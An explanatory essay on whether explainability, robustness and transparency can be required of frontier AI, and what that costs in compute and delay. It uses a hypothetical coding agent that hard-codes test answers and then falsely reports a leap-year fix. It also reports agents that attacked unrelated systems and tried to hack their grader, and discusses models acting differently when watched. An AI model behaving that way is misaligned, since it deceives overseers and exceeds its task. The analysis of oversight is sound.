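# Explainability, robustness and transparency as design requirements for frontier AI, and what they cost in scalability

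## What the requirements are and how their cost is measured

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers train them with very large amounts of compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model), and much of the improvement in these models has come from using more of it. Users, regulators and many researchers also want the models to give reasons for what they do, behave steadily in unusual or hostile conditions, and be open to inspection. People disagree about whether developers can require these properties from the start without making models weaker, more expensive or slower to build. The dispute is hard to follow partly because people use the same few words for different properties, and partly because "cost" can mean extra chips, a worse model or a later release.

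### How developers make a language model

Most frontier models are language models, which take in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculate a probability for every token that might come next. They use a network called a transformer, which turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from other tokens to each list and transforms the result. These intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. A large model has many billions of parameters, or weights, which determine what each layer does to the numbers.

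The weights come from training, and the first and longest stage is pretraining. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure. The weights start at random values. The training program takes a passage of text and has the model assign a probability to each token given the tokens before it. It then computes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the passage. Working backwards through the layers, it adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the passage more likely, then repeats the process with another passage.

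The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token adds 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if the probability was one in a hundred, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among six equally likely tokens.

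Engineers choose the number of layers, the data and the loss, but they don't write rules for grammar, arithmetic or Python, or decide which calculation a particular weight will take part in. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), described the field's many techniques as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from one simpler and less interpretable process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. The loss rewards good prediction whether or not a person could follow the calculation behind it. An engineer may therefore understand a frontier model's program code perfectly and still be unable to tell from it why the model gave a certain answer.

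Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things. It also produces reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, a text for their own use, before they act or answer. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, dates OpenAI's first convincing results with this kind of training to mid-2023. Here too, the developer specifies the score but not how to achieve it, so the model can score well in ways the developer did not intend.

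### The terms, applied to one case

Suppose a company asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) to fix a faulty function that counts the days between two dates. The company's tests check the function on five pairs of dates. After two failed repairs, the agent writes code that recognises those five pairs and returns the expected numbers. Every test passes, but the function is still wrong for other dates. The agent then reports that it has corrected the handling of leap years.

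Interpretability is how far people can understand the internal computation that produced this edit. A researcher might find a pattern in the activations that marks the five pairs as test cases. To learn whether the pattern affected the edit, the researcher would also have to remove it and see whether the edit changed, because a network can carry information that it does not use. This kind of work is called post-hoc interpretability when the developer did not train the model to be interpretable. In built-in interpretability, the developer imposes a legible structure during training, through the architecture, the objective or the data.

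The company, meanwhile, needs a correct and usable reason for this particular output, such as "the function returns memorised answers for five pairs of dates", and has no use for activations. A model's explainability is how far a person can get such a reason. An engineer could find the one in this example by reading the edited code, with no knowledge of the network. Many writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, which hides that a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

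An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computed and is not merely a plausible story. The remark about leap years is plausible and unfaithful. A subtler failure is also possible: the agent might admit to the memorised answers and blame a vague instruction, when what tipped the computation was the two failed attempts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, turn faithfulness into two conditions that one can check. They consider explanations that assign each part of the input, or each internal variable, a share in the output. The first condition is agreement. If someone alters one of those parts, the explanation should predict the change in the logit, so that

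|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the observed change, Δℓ̂ the change that the explanation implies, and ξ a tolerance fixed beforehand. The second condition is validity: training must have prepared the model for the altered state. If an investigator blanks out the test file and the agent has never met a blanked-out file, its reaction may reflect the strangeness of the input and reveal little about the original edit. On this definition an explanation is faithful only relative to a list of alterations and a tolerance, and a bare claim of faithfulness is incomplete.

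If the agent's chain of thought notes that the tests cover only five pairs, a person or a second model reading it can detect the cheating. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect such properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought and actions. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a chain of thought can be inaccurate in many places and still reveal the cheating, and the suspicious edit is also evidence. But monitorability depends on the model doing enough of its work in text. Some designs, called recurrent-depth or looped transformers, pass the internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next token. The more work the model does in those passes, the less a reader may see.

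Robustness is how well a model keeps behaving as intended under unusual inputs or deliberate attack. An agent that repairs functions honestly on ordinary tasks may cheat when the tests contain a mistake, or may obey a comment that an attacker has planted in the files. Developers often respond with adversarial training, in which they create attacks on the model and train it to resist them. This could make an agent very robust without making its workings any easier to understand, and an agent whose workings are perfectly legible could still cheat.

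Transparency is how much people can see of a model's workings and of how its developer made it. Disclosure is the part of transparency that covers what the developer tells users, auditors, governments or the public. If a developer's tests show that the agent memorises answers in three tasks out of a hundred, the developer can publish that figure without knowing the mechanism. It can also learn the mechanism and keep it secret. Improving one of these properties doesn't always improve the others. For example, publishing the exact method for detecting cheats helps auditors, but it also helps anyone who wants to evade detection.

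### When a property becomes a requirement

A desired property becomes a design requirement when it constrains training or release from the start, and when the developer changes or holds back a model that fails. A laboratory that studies a finished model's activations but releases the model whatever it finds is doing research. It would have a requirement if it had decided in advance that a coding agent may memorise test answers in at most one task in a thousand, measured on tests not used in its training, and that an agent above that rate must be sent back for more work.

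Developers can apply a requirement to training, release or scaling. Madsen and colleagues put theirs into training, where the model optimises measures of interpretability as well as text prediction. A release requirement blocks deployment of a model that fails it. Pachocki has proposed a condition on scaling. In Kaplan's summary, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A constraint on training mostly requires more compute, while a condition on release or scaling mostly causes delay, plus the compute for another attempt if the model fails.

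All of them share a weakness with the five pairs of dates, which is that a model may satisfy the measure without having the property the requirement asks for. How well a test measures that property is separate from how much the test costs, and a requirement may cost little because it demands little.

### The scaling law as a yardstick

To price a requirement one has to know what the same resources would have bought without it. Scaling laws make this possible. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data or its compute. A common form, which Hoffmann and colleagues used in their 2022 work on the Chinchilla model and which Madsen and colleagues fit as well, is

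L(P, D) = L∞ + A/P^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss on text held out of training, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited data because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/P^a is the loss due to limited model size. A sets its scale, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for the loss due to limited data. All five constants come from fitting the formula to trained models.

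The exponents imply steeply diminishing returns. If a were 0.3, halving the size term would take about ten times as many parameters. The floor, L∞, is harder to estimate. Madsen and colleagues estimate it at 1.857 nats for their ordinary next-token models, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.52 to 1.93. At 1.857 nats, even a perfect predictor would be as uncertain as if there were about 6.4 equally likely tokens to choose from.

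Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6PD, plus a term for comparing tokens with one another. For a fixed C, a larger model must therefore train on less text. To find the best size, researchers fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes with it, and plot loss against size. The points form a shallow U, and the lowest point marks the best model size for that budget. Repeating this at larger budgets gives a curve of best loss against compute. For Madsen and colleagues' ordinary models, the best loss is proportional to C^−0.060, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 13%. This simpler curve has no floor and holds only over the range of budgets tested.

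To measure the overhead of a requirement, all of this is done twice, with and without the constraint, on the same data and with the same training settings. The overhead is the extra compute needed to reach the same capability once the requirement applies. It can be written as a factor k, where k = 1.04 means an overhead of 4%. Gaps in loss should be converted to compute, because a small gap can mean a large overhead. On a curve with an exponent of 0.060, a loss that is 1% higher at every budget corresponds to a factor of 1.01^(1/0.060) ≈ 1.18, or 18% more compute. A loss that is 5% higher corresponds to about 2.3 times the compute.

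### Four kinds of cost

A fixed overhead is an amount of compute or work, such as writing a set of tests once, that stays the same, or nearly so, however large the model becomes. Its share of the total therefore shrinks with scale. The module of labelled concepts that Madsen and colleagues add to a transformer comes close to this pattern, taking up about 89% of all parameters at the 10-million scale and about 4% at 8 billion.

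A constant multiple is an overhead factor k that is the same at every scale. If adversarial training doubled the compute for both a small model and a large one, k would be 2 for both. The dollar amount of the overhead still grows with the cost of training. 4% of a billion-dollar training run is 40 million dollars, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated November 2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year.

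If a requirement worsens the scaling exponent, k grows with compute. Suppose an ordinary model's loss falls as C^−0.060, a constrained model's falls as C^−0.055, and both start at the same loss with the same compute. After the ordinary model's compute grows a thousandfold, the constrained model needs 1.9 times as much compute to match it. After a millionfold increase, it needs 3.5 times as much, if both curves keep their slopes. A requirement that raised the loss floor L∞ would be worse still, because no amount of compute would bring the constrained model below that floor.

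Calendar delay is time that the developer cannot shorten by spending more or adding chips, such as a six-week outside audit or a pause in training.

People who argue about the cost of a requirement often mean different items on this list, and an experiment at a single model size can't distinguish them. A fixed overhead can look ruinous on a small model but is trivial on a large one. A worse exponent is more dangerous to miss because its effect grows with scale. In the example above, the gap in loss is only about 3.5% after a thousandfold increase, and a test on one small model would have shown nothing. Detecting the gap requires experiments at several widely spaced budgets, as well as precise fits. Madsen and colleagues report a 90% interval of plus or minus 0.002 on the exponent of their ordinary models, which is narrow enough to detect a difference of 0.005 but not one of 0.001.

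### From overhead to time

Developers race one another, so an overhead in compute matters to them largely as a delay, and the conversion is short. Suppose that the largest affordable training run grows g-fold a year. A run t years from now can then use g^t times today's compute. A model under the requirement needs k times today's compute to match what an unconstrained model can do today, so it becomes affordable when g^t = k, which is after

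t = ln k / ln g years.

Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (g = 5), doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, an overhead of 4% equals about nine days of compute growth, and a tenfold overhead equals about 1.4 years.

| Overhead factor k | Delay at g = 2.5 | Delay at g = 4 | Delay at g = 5 | Delay at g = 6 |
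|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 16 days | 10 days | 9 days | 8 days |
| 1.18 | 66 days | 44 days | 38 days | 34 days |
| 2 | 9.1 months | 6.0 months | 5.2 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.3 years |

The top row is only an illustration. Its 4% matches the share of parameters in Madsen and colleagues' concept module, but that share is not a measurement of extra compute.

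The choice of g makes little difference within Epoch AI's interval. The table includes a column for 2.5 because growth may slow. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to expand faster than the world's supply of AI compute by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects their growth to follow chip production more closely once that share is large. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, every overhead would cause a delay about 1.8 times as long as at the current rate. The formula also assumes that the developer waits. A developer with spare compute can use it to cover the overhead instead, which is realistic for a factor of 1.04 but not for a factor of 10.

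A worse exponent makes the delay grow over time, so it can't be reported as a single number. With an exponent of 0.055 instead of 0.060, the constrained developer falls about 33 days further behind for every year of scaling, whatever the value of g.

The formula covers only compute. Calendar delay and the time staff spend making a constrained method work at all are extra. The formula also leaves out better algorithms, which let developers reach the same loss with less compute. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally in a comment reproduced in the Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), attributed a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to such efficiency gains. If they were worth a further factor of three a year, the effective g would be 15 and a tenfold overhead would mean a delay of ten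 months. That holds only if the improvements work equally well under the requirement. If researchers have to adapt each one, the constrained model falls behind in a way that measurements of k don't capture.

Progress has also been uneven. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A requirement that raised this loss by 0.01 would have set the company back five and a half months at the earlier pace and a little over three weeks at the later one. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small. According to the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts it.

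The larger gap is that pretraining loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this difference largely to reinforcement learning. A requirement that affects only that stage, such as a rule that a model's reasoning must stay in readable text, could leave L(P, D) unchanged and still greatly reduce capability. That reduction would show up only in a comparison of finished models on the tasks themselves.

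## Explaining a finished model or building one that can be explained

Post-hoc interpretability studies a model after training, so it doesn't change the training run, while built-in interpretability constrains training and may worsen the scaling law. Advocates of each approach also have general arguments for expecting the other to disappoint, and several of these arguments predate today's frontier models.

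### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known case for leaving human-designed structure out of AI systems is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, a method that can use more of it will eventually overtake one that can't. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they try to improve their systems by building in their own knowledge of the problem. In Sutton's account, this always helps at first and is satisfying, but later the gains level off and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way, until a rival approach based on search and learning at larger scale breaks through.

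Sutton finds this pattern in several fields. The program that beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-made detectors for edges and other features. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so designers should build in only methods for finding structure, not the structure itself. On this view, a layer of human-named concepts inside a language model is like those edge detectors. It is sensible and perhaps useful in a small model, but becomes an obstacle later.

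The history supports a weaker conclusion than this. Sutton chose cases that fit and did not count the ones in which built-in structure survived. He himself notes that modern vision networks keep convolution (applying the same small filter at every position in an image) and certain invariances, which are human ideas about images that scaled. The chess researchers whose methods lost were also using human knowledge in place of computation to make programs play better. An interpretability constraint is meant to make a model understandable, so it could be worth some loss of performance as long as the overhead stays small. Sutton himself says that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other". He thinks they do in practice, partly because researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, but that is not evidence about scaling exponents.

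Sutton's lesson counts most strongly against hand-written content that training cannot change, and less against constraints that are themselves learned at scale. Many interpretable designs contain little hand-written content. A survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), groups these designs under five principles: functional transparency, concept alignment, explicit modularisation, latent sparsity and decomposable representations. Judging by the names, only concept alignment requires human ideas. In the weight-sparse transformers of OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), for example, researchers force most weights to be zero, but training determines which few stay nonzero, an approach close to what Sutton recommends.

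A concept list is a harder case, because Guide Labs fixes its labelled concepts before training the model, which looks very much like building in what people have already discovered. But *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a second, typically much larger set of unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself. This second set protects capability and so answers much of Sutton's objection, but it also lets the model rely on concepts that nobody has labelled.

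### Grown systems and unfamiliar concepts

Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Researchers can find small mechanisms inside a trained model, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but he thinks no description that people could fully understand would capture the model's overall behavior. He also holds that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence and is not directly comparable to it.

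One argument against human-readable designs is that training rewards prediction, and the regularities that predict best may have no name in any human language, especially once a model surpasses people in some field. A model that must work through named concepts will then either lose those regularities or represent them under the wrong name. Madsen and colleagues recognise the second danger and call it concept leakage. For example, an internal variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Changing it would alter the output exactly as the explanation predicts, but the label would still mislead the reader.

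If a model's concepts were wholly foreign, researchers who studied it after training couldn't put them into words either, so this argument also counts against explaining a finished model. Training first and explaining later requires the model's structure to be at least partly translatable, and if it is, it's not clear why a developer couldn't encourage the translatable part during training. The weights are "grown" in training, but the developer still chooses the architecture, the data and the loss, and so has some influence over the result. Pachocki also doesn't conclude that people can do without understanding, since he wants confidence in safety to limit further scaling.

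### Testing in place of explanation

Others doubt that explanation is needed if the testing is good enough. They have developed this position most fully in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether AI tools must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. The camp they call reliabilist points out that doctors prescribe acetaminophen, metformin and many mood stabilisers because experience and trials show that these drugs work, although nobody fully knows how. Reliabilists argue that a diagnostic system that has passed equally careful trials should be accepted on the same basis, and that choosing a less accurate system because people can follow its reasoning would harm the patients it misdiagnoses.

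Critics reply that a drug's measured effect often carries over from the trial to ordinary clinics, whereas a model's accuracy can drop sharply in another hospital in the same city. One paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images from a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. Another calls the comparison with lithium "inapt", because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which considerations went into the decision and can notice that a patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can also notice when a patient is unlike the people in a black box's training data, if the developer documents that data, and that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Their answer seems right, although it replaces a requirement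 for explanation with one for disclosure. *“Just” accuracy?* raises a different objection, that procedural fairness requires explanations when AI helps to allocate medical resources.

For frontier models the analogy with medicines is weaker still. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of tasks, and that the tests are independent samples of the tasks it will meet in use. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

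(1 − p)^n

which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 3,000 tests without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, while showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests. Testers can pay for that. What they can't easily secure is the assumption about sampling, because users, tools and attackers keep changing the tasks. Pachocki points out that more capable models find themselves in environments increasingly different from those in training. He also says that future models must keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. A pill does not act differently because someone is watching, but a model might, and then no number of clean tests would reveal it.

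Blackman and Veerapen limit their defence to tools whose output a clinician weighs with other evidence, and they find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling. A coding agent that edits files and runs programs by itself is closer to those autonomous systems. The argument from medicine therefore supports testing without explanation mainly for well-defined tasks in stable conditions, where a person makes the decision.

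### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the usual demand for "explainable AI" is misguided. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is about decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Developers often explain a black box by fitting a second, simpler model to imitate it. Rudin argues that a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so the imitation must differ from the original in some cases, and its explanation is wrong in those cases. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user may not know which.

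A model built to explain another model can match its outputs while relying on different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But, as Rudin points out, age and criminal history correlate with race, so an imitation can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not.

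This is a strong objection to imitations of a whole model, but it doesn't apply to every explanation, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "The function returns memorised answers for five pairs of dates" is a true account of what the coding agent in the earlier example produced, even though it doesn't replicate the agent's behaviour elsewhere. Researchers who alter a model's own activations and observe the effect aren't fitting an imitation either, though they can go wrong in other ways. Rudin's claim that "Explanations must be wrong" should therefore read "wrong or incomplete", and how much the gaps matter depends on the decision being made.

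Her second argument is that black boxes are often unnecessary. It rests on what the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect, after a film with four conflicting accounts of one murder: many different models often fit the same data about equally well. For a class of models F, the Rashomon set is

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where L is the loss, f* the best model in the class and θ a small tolerance. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand.

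Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, illustrate this with loan data from the US credit-scoring company FICO. The data came from a competition whose organisers had asked for explanations of black boxes because they believed that accurate interpretable models did not exist. Seven kinds of model predicted default from 23 facts about each borrower's credit history, with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. An eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%. An interpretable model that adds up a few sub-scores had the highest accuracy, although most of these differences are within the margin of error. A decision tree with only seven end points reached about 72%.

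*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, gives the formal version. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ as functions. If we fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as possible into the Rashomon set, each ball contains a simple model, so the set holds at least as many simple models as there are balls. A larger Rashomon set can fit more balls, which raises this minimum.

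Finding one can be difficult. For models made of logical rules, Rudin proposes to minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, training keeps an extra rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best rules is computationally hard in general, but an algorithm did it in under a minute for data from Broward County, Florida. The resulting model predicts an arrest within two years if a person is an 18- to 20-year-old man, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

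Making a model interpretable can also improve its accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting those improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

### Whether the Rashomon argument carries over to language

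Most of this evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables, such as age or debt, and Rudin's later work limits the argument accordingly. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) distinguishes noisy problems, such as predicting loan defaults, which depend partly on chance, from non-noisy ones, such as recognising a chair in a picture. Noise makes complicated models overfit, which forces analysts towards simpler ones and leaves many models about equally good (the Rashomon effect). She counts vision and language as non-noisy, says that enormously complex neural networks dominate both, and accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there. Rudin and colleagues add that the set of good models can be extremely small when a complicated function generates the labels without noise.

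Predicting the next token involves a great deal of chance, as the earlier estimate of irreducible loss implied, so language does not obviously belong in the non-noisy category. But this noise doesn't push developers towards simple models as it does in credit scoring. With a trillion or more training tokens, much of the chance variation averages out, and larger models continue to predict unseen text better. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review by Rudin and others, suggests as a rule of thumb that a problem's Rashomon set is probably large if very different kinds of algorithm perform similarly on it. On text, transformers perform much better than other kinds of algorithm, and there is no reason to expect a model as simple as a seven-branch decision tree to write working code.

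Language models do have a large Rashomon set in another sense, because two training runs can produce equally good networks with quite different internal mechanisms. But the packing argument only works if every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that assumption has no evident counterpart for transformers. Without it, having many good models does not imply that any of them is readable.

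A more modest claim is still possible, that some members of the set may be partly readable even though they are large. Rudin has always held that interpretability means different things in different domains. For images, she describes a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts it has learned, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as the black-box network it was derived from. This is encouraging, because vision is one of the problems where her theory gives the least reason to expect an interpretable model. However, only the final comparison is readable, and an ordinary deep network still computes the features being compared. It will take experiments to find out whether language models can have even this much structure without a growing loss of capability.

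Rudin and colleagues would make interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions, with exceptions that include cases where there is no practical way to create one. A frontier developer could claim that exception today. Rudin's milder policy proposal would still apply, requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Developers would then have to look for a good interpretable model, even if none turned out to exist.

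Her theory also gives a reason not to leave explanation until after training. A finished model is a fixed, complicated function without noise, and few alternatives fit such a function. Rudin and colleagues conclude that approximating an already chosen model will generally involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, even if the original problem had none. A developer can choose among many equally good models during training, but someone explaining a finished model is limited to that model.

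### Explanations that training did not make valid

Madsen and colleagues argue for Guide Labs that ordinary training rewards only prediction, while each method for explaining the result assumes further structure that nothing in training encourages. This argument doesn't depend on how many good models there are. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. A gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimally small change to the input, but the user wants to know what would happen if a word were missing. Deleting the word may put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into candidate features, can reconstruct the activations without identifying the units the model computes with. Any of these methods may work, but none is guaranteed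 to.

Their remedy is to impose the conditions for a valid explanation during training. Besides agreement and validity, which the previous section described, they require that the variables in the explanation take part in computing the output, that the human descriptions of those variables be accurate, and that the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction. Their concept layer gives each logit the form

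ℓ = Σ φ_c + ρ

where φ_c is the contribution of concept c and ρ is whatever no concept accounts for. Removing concept c at this layer changes the logit by exactly φ_c, so the explanation's prediction needs no tolerance for error. Training on text with randomly masked words, meanwhile, makes a missing word a familiar input.

The premises are plausible, but they show only that post-hoc explanations come without a guarantee. A researcher can still test an explanation by using it to predict what an alteration will do and then making that alteration. If the predictions keep holding for alterations that played no part in forming the explanation, it satisfies the agreement condition for that kind of alteration, however the model was trained. Someone has to repeat the test for every new model and every new kind of question. Madsen and colleagues also object that a post-hoc explanation describes just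 one of many equally good models. This matters to a scientist who wants to learn about the world from a model, but much less to a person affected by the particular model a company deployed.

The built-in guarantee is also narrow. The equation is exact, but it covers only the last step, from concepts to logits, and doesn't explain how the many earlier layers determined that a concept was present. To trace a concept back to the prompt, Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a masked word to the real one. Training presents masks and words but not the numerical blends between them, so it is doubtful that this path stays within what the model saw in training, as Madsen and colleagues claim. They say explicitly, though, that their definition covers answers to specified questions, not an understanding of every neuron. OpenAI similarly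 presents its sparse models as a complement to the analysis of ordinary ones.

### What would count against each side

Sutton expects built-in structure to look good early and fail later, so interpretable models that match ordinary ones at small scale are little evidence against him. Stronger evidence would be a family of constrained models whose loss falls with the same exponent as ordinary models' loss, across widely spaced compute budgets that reach close to the frontier. A reliably worse exponent or a higher loss floor would count against building interpretability in. So would finding that the unlabelled part of the model accounts for more of the prediction as the model grows, which would be harder to notice because the model keeps its capability.

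Rudin's claim is harder to refute, because a failure to find an interpretable model may only mean that the search was poor. Breiman judged decision trees to be mediocre predictors based on his own 1984 algorithm, and Rudin notes that modern algorithms find much better trees. One interpretable language model that performed poorly would therefore be weak evidence against her claim. Stronger evidence would be a performance gap that appeared under several quite different interpretability constraints and persisted as researchers put more compute and effort into closing it.

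Guide Labs' case for built-in interpretability would be much weaker if explanations of ordinary models predicted the effects of new changes to a model as well as built-in explanations do, and kept doing so as models grew. If explanations of ordinary models convinced readers but failed to predict those effects, the plan to train first and explain later would be in doubt.

The case for relying on testing would be weaker if a system passed large, careful tests and then failed for a reason that an explanation would have exposed. Rudin cites a case that comes close, in which a neural network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. Such a network can do well at one hospital and badly at another. But if reviewers with explanations caught no more such faults than reviewers with only the test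 results, a developer would have little safety reason to provide explanations.

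## Whether scaling should wait for understanding

If explanations of frontier models lag behind the models' capabilities, and testing can't make up the difference, developers could still slow down. Several leaders of frontier laboratories now argue that capability should advance only as fast as developers can understand and monitor what they build. They disagree about what a developer should wait for, and most of their proposals are not yet law.

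### Amodei's three essays

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He was willing to bet that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced systems, like an MRI scan. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He argued that a model's behaviour alone would not show whether it was deceitful, just as asking people whether they are terrorists would not identify the terrorists.

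His requests were modest by comparison. He urged researchers and rival companies to work on interpretability. He wanted governments to make developers disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, but opposed requiring the scans themselves because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He also supported export controls on chips to China, which he thought might give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. None of these measures would have stopped anyone from training a larger model. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but Amodei named no consequence for missing that goal.

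By September 2026, Amodei wanted a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the grader scoring them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

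He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to verify its safety practices and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

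Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, according to passages quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The legislation would control the pace of development by "blocking the training or deployment of models" that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

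These are proposals to legislators. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period for itself and had already postponed a pretraining run. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time, but until then the company can change them.

Interpretability became less central to Amodei's argument over these 19 months. In 2025, it was his reason for wanting more time. In the later essays, a developer waits for alignment, security and outside confirmation, and looking inside the model is one of several means to those ends. Amodei therefore no longer holds, if he ever did, that scaling should wait for interpretability itself.

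### Pachocki's safety bars

In *An Alien Mind*, published six days before Amodei's September essay, Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He bases this partly on his view that monitoring is becoming less reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards that developers must meet before scaling further. Pachocki wants commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

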